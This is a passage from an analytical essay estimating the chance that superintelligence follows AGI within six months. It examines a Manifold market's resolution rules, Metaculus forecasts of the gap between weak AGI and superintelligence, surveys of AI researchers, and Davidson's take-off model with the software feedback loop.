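Brockman was predicting how people would see Astra in hindsight. If most experts came to agree with him in 2029 and dated the first AGI to 3 September 2026, the six-month window would have closed on 3 March 2027, long before anyone knew it had opened. If no ASI had appeared by then, "After 2030 / Never" would be the right answer, even if one were built in 2028. People who traded in 2028 would have been betting on a question that was already decided.

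Late agreement could also make a slow take-off count as a fast one. If an ASI appeared in February 2027 and automated much of the insurance industry within two weeks, while experts were still arguing about whether Astra was an AGI, Nim could not confidently pay out on "Before 2030" until they settled it. If that took until 2032, Nim might already have resolved the market the other way, since the last answer looks correct at the start of 2031 if nobody has established a fast take-off.

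Experts who date AGI in hindsight will also know when ASI arrived, which could sway their choice between two plausible models. Better evidence may not help much if the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, is right to expect that AGI will blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point even afterwards.

### Mathematics as disruptive change

Nim's examples of disruptive change include solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, and AI produced several of these within three months of Astra's launch:

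- On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.
- In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event that mathematicians call "The Drop".
- On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. On the same day, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

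All of them fall inside a window that opened on 3 September, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is clearly a long-standing problem. People in the field were surprised as well. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Williams.

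It is harder to say whether an AGI was responsible. OpenAI used an internal model stronger than Astra to find the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra then helped to formalise and check the proof. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. The distinction matters less for the market, though, because if Astra is an AGI, a more capable general model from the same company must be one too. The internal model might have come first, since OpenAI announced its result only five days after Astra's launch. In that case, the clock would have started earlier.

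Alpöge used Claude, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts only if experts also regard Claude as an AGI. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution is enough for Nim's example about mathematics.

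People might soon have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without it and shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still checking it. This is a weak objection, though, because Nim does not require that the change would have been impossible without AI.

OpenAI also said that Astra itself had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields including group theory, coding theory and high-dimensional geometry, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A trader who accepts Astra as an AGI could rely on these results without deciding anything about Claude.

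Under the looser reading of the rules, an AGI may cause the change and one item from the list is enough. If Astra was the first AGI, the disruptive-change condition is already met. Only the ASI is missing, and it would have to exist by 3 March 2027. Under the stricter reading, none of this mathematics counts, because an ASI must cause the change and there is no good case that one exists. A system that fails at 40 per cent of complex professional tasks is not far better than the best humans at virtually everything, even if it is very good at mathematics. An ASI that arrived on 1 March 2027 could still meet the stricter condition if it solved a famous problem the next day.

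Under the looser reading, anyone betting on a fast take-off has reason to hope that Brockman and Huang were wrong, unless they expect a superintelligence within weeks. Suppose a trader sees a 25 per cent chance that experts will eventually name Astra as the first AGI, and a 4 per cent chance of an ASI by 3 March 2027 if they do. Those cases add only 1 percentage point to "Before 2030" and 24 points to "After 2030 / Never".

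## Metaculus: how many months from weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus is a website where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets. Two of its questions are about how many months will pass between the first "weak AGI" and a superintelligence. A fixed list of tests defines weak AGI, so the questions don't depend on whether Brockman or anyone else considers Astra an AGI. Unlike the Manifold market, neither question requires disruptive change, so they measure only the time between two levels of capability.

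### Two end events

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posted in December 2021, the user casens (2021) asked how long it would take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Such an AI can do any task that people could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each field. The examples range from scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize to psychotherapy, cooking and professional sport. The AI can build specialists instead of doing everything itself, so one robot could beat professional footballers and another could perform brain surgery. It also doesn't need every skill in advance, as long as it can learn or invent the ability to do any given task in less than seven days.

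This is a lower mental standard than Bostrom's, because matching the best people is enough, but it adds a physical standard that Bostrom's definition lacks. The wording allows the AI to "design" robots, but doesn't make clear whether somebody must also build them. That affects how hard the physical standard is to meet, because a week might be plenty of time for a superintelligence to design a robot footballer but is very little time to manufacture one.

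The older question does not involve robots. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett (2020) asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent oracle. "Oracle" is Bostrom's term for an AI that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world.

Forecasters can submit predictions on the first question until 2150 and on the second until 2200, so anyone who expects a gap of many decades is unlikely to learn whether they were right.

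### Four tests for weak AGI

The start event has its own question, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened two years before casens wrote the superintelligence question. One system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret
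- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The rules describe all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. They also require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game. A chatbot that handed the controls to a separate game-playing program would not qualify. The system must also be public, so a secret AGI in a laboratory would not start this clock, although it would start Nim's.

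AI has probably passed the first three tests. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news article, reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. That left only the Atari game, which the blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also treats as the one remaining obstacle.

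Mollick's list includes three different models, though, and Anthony requires a single model to pass all three tests. A current model could presumably do so, but the rules require fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more. A strict judge could therefore reject its SAT result, even though AI's ability is least in doubt on that test.

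### The game that keeps the question open

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a pyramid of connected rooms for keys while avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. Several rooms are dark unless the player has found a torch. Beating the first level would not satisfy the rule, because a player can finish it after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map of the level.

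The limit of 100 hours of play is another difficulty. At 60 frames a second, it allows 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two programs designed for exploration, its own and the older Go-Explore, neither of which could take the SAT. They reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60 per cent of runs, and the median successful run took 43 million frames for TopoExplore and 42 million for Go-Explore. If these are ordinary game frames, that is almost 200 hours, nearly twice the limit.

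General-purpose models have had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could tell from the screen that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controls a computer, had similar trouble with a simplified platform game made for the experiment. It got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was climbing, and it finished the game once a person told it to keep pressing "up". The post argues that Operator met the original intention of the Atari test. That seems generous, because Operator needed a lot of help and the game was designed to accommodate its poor vision.

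Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that working out what to do is no longer the main obstacle. However, those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time. A leading laboratory could perhaps pass the test soon if it tried, but it has little commercial reason to work on an old Atari game.

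This might explain why the forecast for weak AGI has hardly moved. The median date was 2 October 2027 in November 2024, 17 October 2027 a year later, and 3 September 2027 in the second half of 2026. It came forward by only one month over two years in which AI improved greatly. By contrast, the median for a harder threshold, which Metaculus calls "general AI", moved from June 2033 to November 2030 between October 2025 and the second half of 2026. The weak-AGI forecast may now be mostly a guess about when somebody will try the game.

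### The forecasts

The "middle half" in this table runs from the lower to the upper quartile. The last column is an estimate, which the next part explains.

| End event | Date of forecast | Median gap (months) | Middle half (months) | Forecasters | Estimated chance of six months or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–142 | 283 | 15% |
| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.15–120 | 320 | 20% |
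| Superintelligent AI | October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.46–135 | 332 | 18% |
| Superintelligent AI | Second half of 2026 | 28.1 | 8.45–117 | 357 | 19% |
| Superintelligent oracle | Late 2024 | 19.7 | 4.47–119 | 231 | 29% |
| Superintelligent oracle | February 2025 | 19.1 | 4.99–97.8 | 233 | 28% |
| Superintelligent oracle | October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.02–159 | 240 | 28% |

The Metaculus median for superintelligent AI was even higher in September 2024, at 48 months. It had fallen to 42.2 months when casens's question had 283 forecasters, and most of the later fall came before July 2025. The oracle forecast has stayed at around 20 months throughout.

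The forecasts are spread widely around their medians. The middle half of the latest forecast for superintelligent AI runs from less than nine months to almost ten years. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 12.1 per cent chance to a gap of more than 50 years and a 1.2 per cent chance to a gap of less than a day. The oracle forecasts have similar extremes. In late 2024, the forecast on Barnett's question was 3.9 per cent for a gap of less than a day and 16.1 per cent for one of more than 30 years. By February 2025, those figures had fallen to 3.1 and 14.6 per cent.

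An oracle should come no later than a superintelligent AI, since an AI that can do every task as well as the best humans can presumably also answer questions. The October 2025 medians fit that order, at 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 for the superintelligent AI, but the upper quartiles do not. Forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, and the same chance that the superintelligent AI would take more than 135. One person could not consistently believe both unless they thought an oracle had to do something a superintelligent AI did not. More likely, the two questions attracted different people, and few of them compared their answers.

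### The chance of six months or less

The latest lower quartile for superintelligent AI is 8.45 months, so the forecast chance of a gap under six months is below 25 per cent. For the oracle, the lower quartile is 5.02 months, so that chance is above 25 per cent.

A more exact figure requires an assumption about the shape of the forecast. Waiting times are often modelled with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. This rules out negative gaps, allows very long ones, and makes a gap of less than half the median as likely as one of more than twice the median.

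On a bell curve, the lower quartile is 0.6745 standard deviations below the median. For superintelligent AI, the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is therefore:

σ = (ln 28.1 − ln 8.45) / 0.6745 = (3.336 − 2.134) / 0.6745 = 1.78

The next step is to find how many standard deviations six months is from the median:

z = (ln 6 − ln 28.1) / 1.78 = (1.792 − 3.336) / 1.78 = −0.87

The estimated chance of a gap of six months or less is about 19 per cent, the share of a bell curve that lies below z = −0.87. For the oracle, the same calculation uses a median of 22.4 months and a lower quartile of 5.02 months, and gives σ = 2.22, z = −0.59 and a chance of 28 per cent.

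This method ignores the upper quartile, which can therefore serve as a check. A log-normal curve through the other two points puts the upper quartile for superintelligent AI at 93 months, but forecasters put it at 117. For the oracle, the curve gives 100 months and forecasters give 159. The forecasts therefore have longer tails than the curve. Setting the curve's width from the lower and upper quartiles, with the same median, would raise the 19 per cent estimate to 21 per cent.

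The curve also fits badly for very short gaps. Fitted to the July 2025 forecast, it gives almost no chance of a gap of less than a day, whereas forecasters gave 1.2 per cent. Some of them evidently thought the first weak AGI might already be superintelligent.

These problems make little difference at six months. The July 2025 forecast gave a 1.2 per cent chance of superintelligence within one day of weak AGI and a 25 per cent chance within 8.15 months. A straight line between those points gives 19 per cent at six months, and a line on a logarithmic scale gives 24 per cent. The log-normal estimate was 20 per cent. Forecasters therefore gave a chance of about one in five, though the agreement between methods does not show that the forecast is a good one.

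### Why the medians seem to clash

Adding the latest median gap to the latest median date for weak AGI may not give a reliable date for superintelligence. September 2027 plus 28 months is January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for general AI, 8 November 2030.

That order looks impossible, because general AI should be much easier to achieve than superintelligence. Longterm Wiki lists its requirements as a hard Turing test, the assembly of a model car, and high scores on MMLU and APPS. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many academic subjects, the system must average 90 per cent and get at least 75 per cent in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90 per cent at the first attempt. The rules again require a unified system, and Matuschak quotes them as saying that this one should be able to report its progress while it assembles the car. An AI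 that could do every task as well as the best humans would almost certainly meet these requirements.

The mistake is to add the medians, which is no more reliable than subtracting one median date from another. Suppose that a forecaster thinks these three invented futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap from weak AGI | Gap from general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
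| Early start, slow take-off | January 2027 | November 2030 | January 2037 | 120 months | 74 months |
| Fast take-off | September 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 | 12 months | 5 months |
| Late start | September 2031 | January 2033 | January 2034 | 28 months | 12 months |

The median dates for weak AGI and general AI are September 2027 and November 2030, and the median gap from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months, all the same as on Metaculus. Superintelligence comes after general AI in every future, and its median date is January 2034. That is four years later than January 2030, the date given by adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI. The two medians come from different futures, so their sum is not the date of superintelligence in any of them.

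With averages, unlike medians, the date of superintelligence always equals the date of weak AGI plus the gap between them, provided that all three averages exist. But the average gap is much longer than the median gap. In the July 2025 forecast, the 12.1 per cent chance of a gap of more than 600 months alone adds at least 73 months to the average. Counting the other quarters of the distribution at their shortest possible values brings the average to at least 97 months, more than three times the median of 29.9.

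The forecasts may still be inconsistent with one another. About 1,800 people have forecast weak AGI and 1,900 general AI, but only 357 have forecast the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, and these groups need not agree. Forecasters noticed a larger mismatch some years ago, when the median date for general AI was 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, but the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was only about ten months. One person could just about hold both views if they thought take-off would probably be either very quick or extremely slow, but it seems more likely that the forecasters on one question had not looked at the other.

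### How the start event changes the answer

In the same three futures, an easier start event makes the take-off look slower, even though the AI and the date of superintelligence are unchanged. The median gap from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months, and no future has a gap of six months or less. When the start event is general AI, the median gap is 12 months, and one of the three futures has a gap under six months.

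The 19 per cent from Metaculus is therefore not an estimate of the chance that superintelligence will follow within six months of the AGI in Nim's market. If experts wait for something closer to general AI before they agree that AGI exists, the chance should be higher, as long as the end event stays the same. They might wait even longer than that. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that passes the general-AI tests will not seem like a real AGI to the market's creator. Only seven people had traded, for a total of 77 mana, so the figure is little more than a few people's opinion.

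The end event also differs. casens requires a superintelligence that can handle physical work, directly or through robots it designs, while Nim does not mention physical work. A system that was superhuman at everything done on a computer might meet Nim's definition months or years before it met casens's. This too would make the chance higher on Manifold, before allowing for the disruption that Nim also requires.

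The weak-AGI tests are easy enough to make the interval long, but the recorded interval could still be short if laboratories keep ignoring one of them, the game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a system capable of passing all four tests exists in December 2026, but nobody tests it on the game until December 2027, and superintelligence arrives in May 2028. The official gap would be five months, even though the real one was 17.

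## Expert surveys: what happens within two years of human-level AI

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how likely superintelligence is within two years of human-level AI, and within 30 years. The median answer for two years was 10 per cent in the 2012–13, 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### The first poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the term AGI in case respondents associated it with a particular camp. Assuming that HLMI would exist one day, respondents estimated the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The last two columns show the median answers.

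| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the responses and were the most confident of a short interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors among the respondents were leading experts. Their median probability for superintelligence within two years was half the overall median. The overall mean was 19 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave much higher probabilities.

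Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, but only three did, too few to show whether the missing answers would have been different.

### Surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led much larger surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the rounds of 2022 and 2023, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. All had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The questions were almost the same as in the 2016 round, so the medians are easy to compare:

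| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

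Each respondent saw only a random subset of the questions. The 2023 figures for vastly superhuman AI come from about 280 people, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The last row concerns a version of Good's argument, in which feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years once AI does nearly all research and development. A respondent could give that argument an even chance of being right and still think vastly superhuman AI unlikely within two years, because the argument covers a longer period and concerns the pace of technology rather than how far AI surpasses people.

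Respondents also thought a dramatic acceleration of technology within two years was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. This suggests that, in Nim's market, the disruption may be easier to achieve than the ASI, especially since Nim's examples of disruption, such as one solved mathematical problem, are far more modest than a worldwide acceleration.

Grace's HLMI is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. The definition, introduced in the 2016 round and described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to superintelligence as casens defines it on Metaculus. The end event is also harder, since the AI must be vastly better than humans at all professions, not just most. The two changes may have cancelled out, leaving the median at 10 per cent. Or respondents may not have thought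 hard about either definition and may have chosen 10 per cent as a natural round number for "unlikely".

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The most recent published answers about the interval are therefore three years old, and researchers' views may have changed considerably since. In 2023, 35 per cent said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the two figures are only a rough sign of a shift.

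### From two years to six months

Müller and Bostrom treat the two-year answer as the chance of a fast take-off. For a six-month take-off it gives only an upper limit. If T is the interval in years, then:

P(T ≤ 0.5) ≤ P(T ≤ 2)

A respondent who gives 10 per cent for two years cannot consistently give more than 10 per cent for six months. The same limit applies to the median of all the answers. Anything more precise depends on how the 10 per cent is spread over the two years:

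| Assumption | Chance within six months |
|---|---|
| All of it falls after the first six months | 0% |
| A log-normal curve fits the medians for 2 and 30 years | 2% |
| It is spread evenly over the two years | 2.5% |
| Half falls on the first day and the rest is spread evenly | 6% |
| All of it falls in the first six months | 10% |

The log-normal estimate uses the 2023 medians of 10 per cent within 2 years and 60 per cent within 30. On a bell curve, those points lie 1.282 standard deviations below the middle and 0.253 above it:

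σ = (ln 30 − ln 2) / (0.253 + 1.282) = 1.76

The median gap is then about 19 years, and six months lies 2.07 standard deviations below it on a log scale, which gives a 2 per cent chance of a gap of six months or less. But a log-normal curve can be fitted to any two such points, so the fit is no evidence that the gap follows a log-normal distribution. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that even the surveys' arrival dates depend on judgements about how to fit and combine the curves, although each respondent gave three points for them.

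The unevenness of AI abilities is a good reason to put more of the probability near the start. Grace's HLMI has to beat people at every task, and by the time it masters the last one, it may already be vastly better than people at most of the others. The 6 per cent in the table therefore seems at least as reasonable as the 2 per cent.

Even the upper limit of 10 per cent is only about half the 19 per cent estimated from the Metaculus forecast for superintelligent AI. The Metaculus forecast has a much easier starting threshold, which should lengthen the time between the two milestones, but its end threshold is also easier, which should shorten it.

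None of these percentages applies directly to Nim's market. Experts might agree that AGI exists long before machines can beat people at every task, and Nim might count a system as ASI even if it is not vastly better than people at all professions.

### Can the answers be trusted?

Small changes in wording can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. Although the two events sound almost identical, the forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they asked about several individual jobs before asking about all occupations, which might have made full automation seem further off.

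The format of a question also affects the answers. Respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed dates gave answers that implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years, while those who were asked when it would reach fixed probabilities gave answers that implied 17 years. The questions about superintelligence ask for probabilities at fixed periods of 2 and 30 years, which is the format that produced the later dates for HLMI. If it has the same effect here, asking "how many years until there is a 10 per cent chance?" would produce an answer of less than two years.

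The response rate was 15 per cent in 2023 and 17 per cent in 2022. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that it wrote to about 20,000 researchers individually, did not mention risk in the invitation and offered payment. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent both overall and among people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. This is decent evidence that campaigners did not distort the answers about extinction, but AI Impacts did not report the same check for the answers about the interval after human-level AI.

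A bigger problem is that only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most of the others were probably giving a first impression of what would happen two years after its arrival. Researchers can also be badly wrong about their own field. In 2023, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Williams reported that by November 2026 AI had helped to solve several such problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

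Grace argues that the surveys are still worth using because decisions about AI rest on guesses either way. A government deciding whether to regulate AI already relies on some view of its future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Averages can also be fairly accurate when individual answers are not, provided the errors do not all point the same way. The surveys show that the typical researcher in 2023 thought a take-off within two years unlikely but did not dismiss it. They cannot be used to determine whether the chance within six months is 2 per cent or 8 per cent.

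### A forecast of three times the speed

In an August 2025 study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked how much AI progress might speed up. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

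This is a forecast of how fast progress would be, not of how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. If that step would take three years at the old speed, a threefold acceleration would shorten it to one year, which is longer than the six months allowed in Nim's market. A tenfold acceleration would shorten it to less than four months.

A short burst of progress might also miss METR's threshold, which requires six years' worth of progress in two years. Suppose progress continues at its old speed from January 2027 until the middle of 2028. The last six months of 2028 would then have to bring four and a half years' worth, or nine times the old speed. Seven times the old speed might be enough for a fast take-off but would not meet the threshold.

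Participants also gave forecasts conditional on AI reaching certain milestones. Assuming AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. The milestone closest to AGI was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

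The two groups disagreed even more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18 per cent for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Nim requires much less disruption, but the disagreement shows that forecasters who expect similar AI progress can expect very different consequences.

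With only 18 participants, METR treats the results as suggestive. They also predate a sharp rise in the automation of AI research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

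### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One round, in November and December 2025, asked about AI's effect on AI research. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One commenter replied that this meant solving five problems out of 15, when earlier models had already solved three between them. This is weak evidence, but experts who underestimate progress before AGI may also underestimate it afterwards.

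Another of the panel's questions described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that respondents had predicted what share of the panel would choose the scenario as the best match for reality. A respondent could be sure that AI will not be that capable and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the scenario, because the evidence will be ambiguous. The institute later corrected its wording.

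In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This test is close to the expert consensus in Nim's rules, except that the panel's votes can be counted. The AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming the panel does agree, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

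A footnote describes a higher threshold, at which a commercial AI outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work. If the same people gave dates for both thresholds, the gap between each person's two dates would roughly estimate the time from AGI to something near superintelligence. The institute's summary gives median dates only for the lower threshold.

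## From 20% to 100% of tasks: Davidson's measure and the software feedback loop

The forecasts discussed so far all need a date for AGI or human-level AI. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead measured take-off from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point when it could automate all of them.

### The time from 20% to 100%

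Davidson says AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His measure weights tasks by their economic value. Businesses don't have to adopt the AI, so an AI that could do a tax accountant's work would count even if every firm still employed accountants. This keeps slow adoption from affecting the measure, but it also means that nobody can directly observe when AI passes 20 per cent, and two economists could disagree by years about the date.

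Davidson gave these probabilities in 2023, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Length of take-off | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research only | World economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The third column measures the time from automating 20 per cent of AI research to automating all of it. That takes longer because Davidson expected AI research to be automated earlier than other work. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research and speeding up its own development. The last column assumes that training an AGI takes about 100,000 times less computing power than his median estimate.

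These figures depend on how difficult the remaining tasks are and how fast AI progresses. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. He expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold. A tenfold increase would take 17 months and six months respectively.

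The gap in computing power could be tenfold if human and chimpanzee brains are a good guide. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large, trained on correspondingly more data, needs roughly ten times the computing power. Davidson doubted that chimpanzees could do even 20 per cent of human tasks.

But computers are good at different things from people, so AI might automate the first 20 per cent of tasks long before the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, without coming close to doing everything. Astra fits this second, uneven pattern better, because it is far stronger at mathematics than at office processes.

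Davidson's interval ends roughly where Nim's six months begin, because most experts would surely call an AI an AGI if it could do every cognitive task as well as a professional. His probabilities of 10 per cent for three months and 25 per cent for a year therefore apply to the approach to AGI. His best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. He gave no probability for six months.

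Davidson's interval from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks may already have begun for AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for lightly supervised AI research in August 2026 suggests that AI had passed the 20 per cent mark by then, though the figure is one company's count of its own work and not quite Davidson's measure.

### When software improves itself

Once AI can do all AI research, the number of AI researchers depends on computing power. GovAI estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models produce). In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. GovAI allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

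These researchers could improve the software they run on, so that the same chips support more of them, or better ones. If this loop accelerates progress without new hardware, it is a software intelligence explosion. But research gets harder as people and machines use up the easy discoveries, which works against the loop.

The balance between the two is usually written as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a laboratory has done 100 units of research and does another 10 each month, so doubling its total takes ten months. For simplicity, assume its AI workforce grows only at the end of each doubling, in proportion to the improvement in software. The next doubling needs 200 more units, and the one after that 400. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

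| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

With r at 1, the second doubling takes twice as much research, but the workforce is twice as large, so it still takes ten months. Below 1, the research needed grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. Above 1, progress speeds up, but not necessarily quickly. With r at 1.2, even an endless series of doublings would take 77 months in total.

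GovAI writes the same idea as an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means that extra labour speeds up research more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

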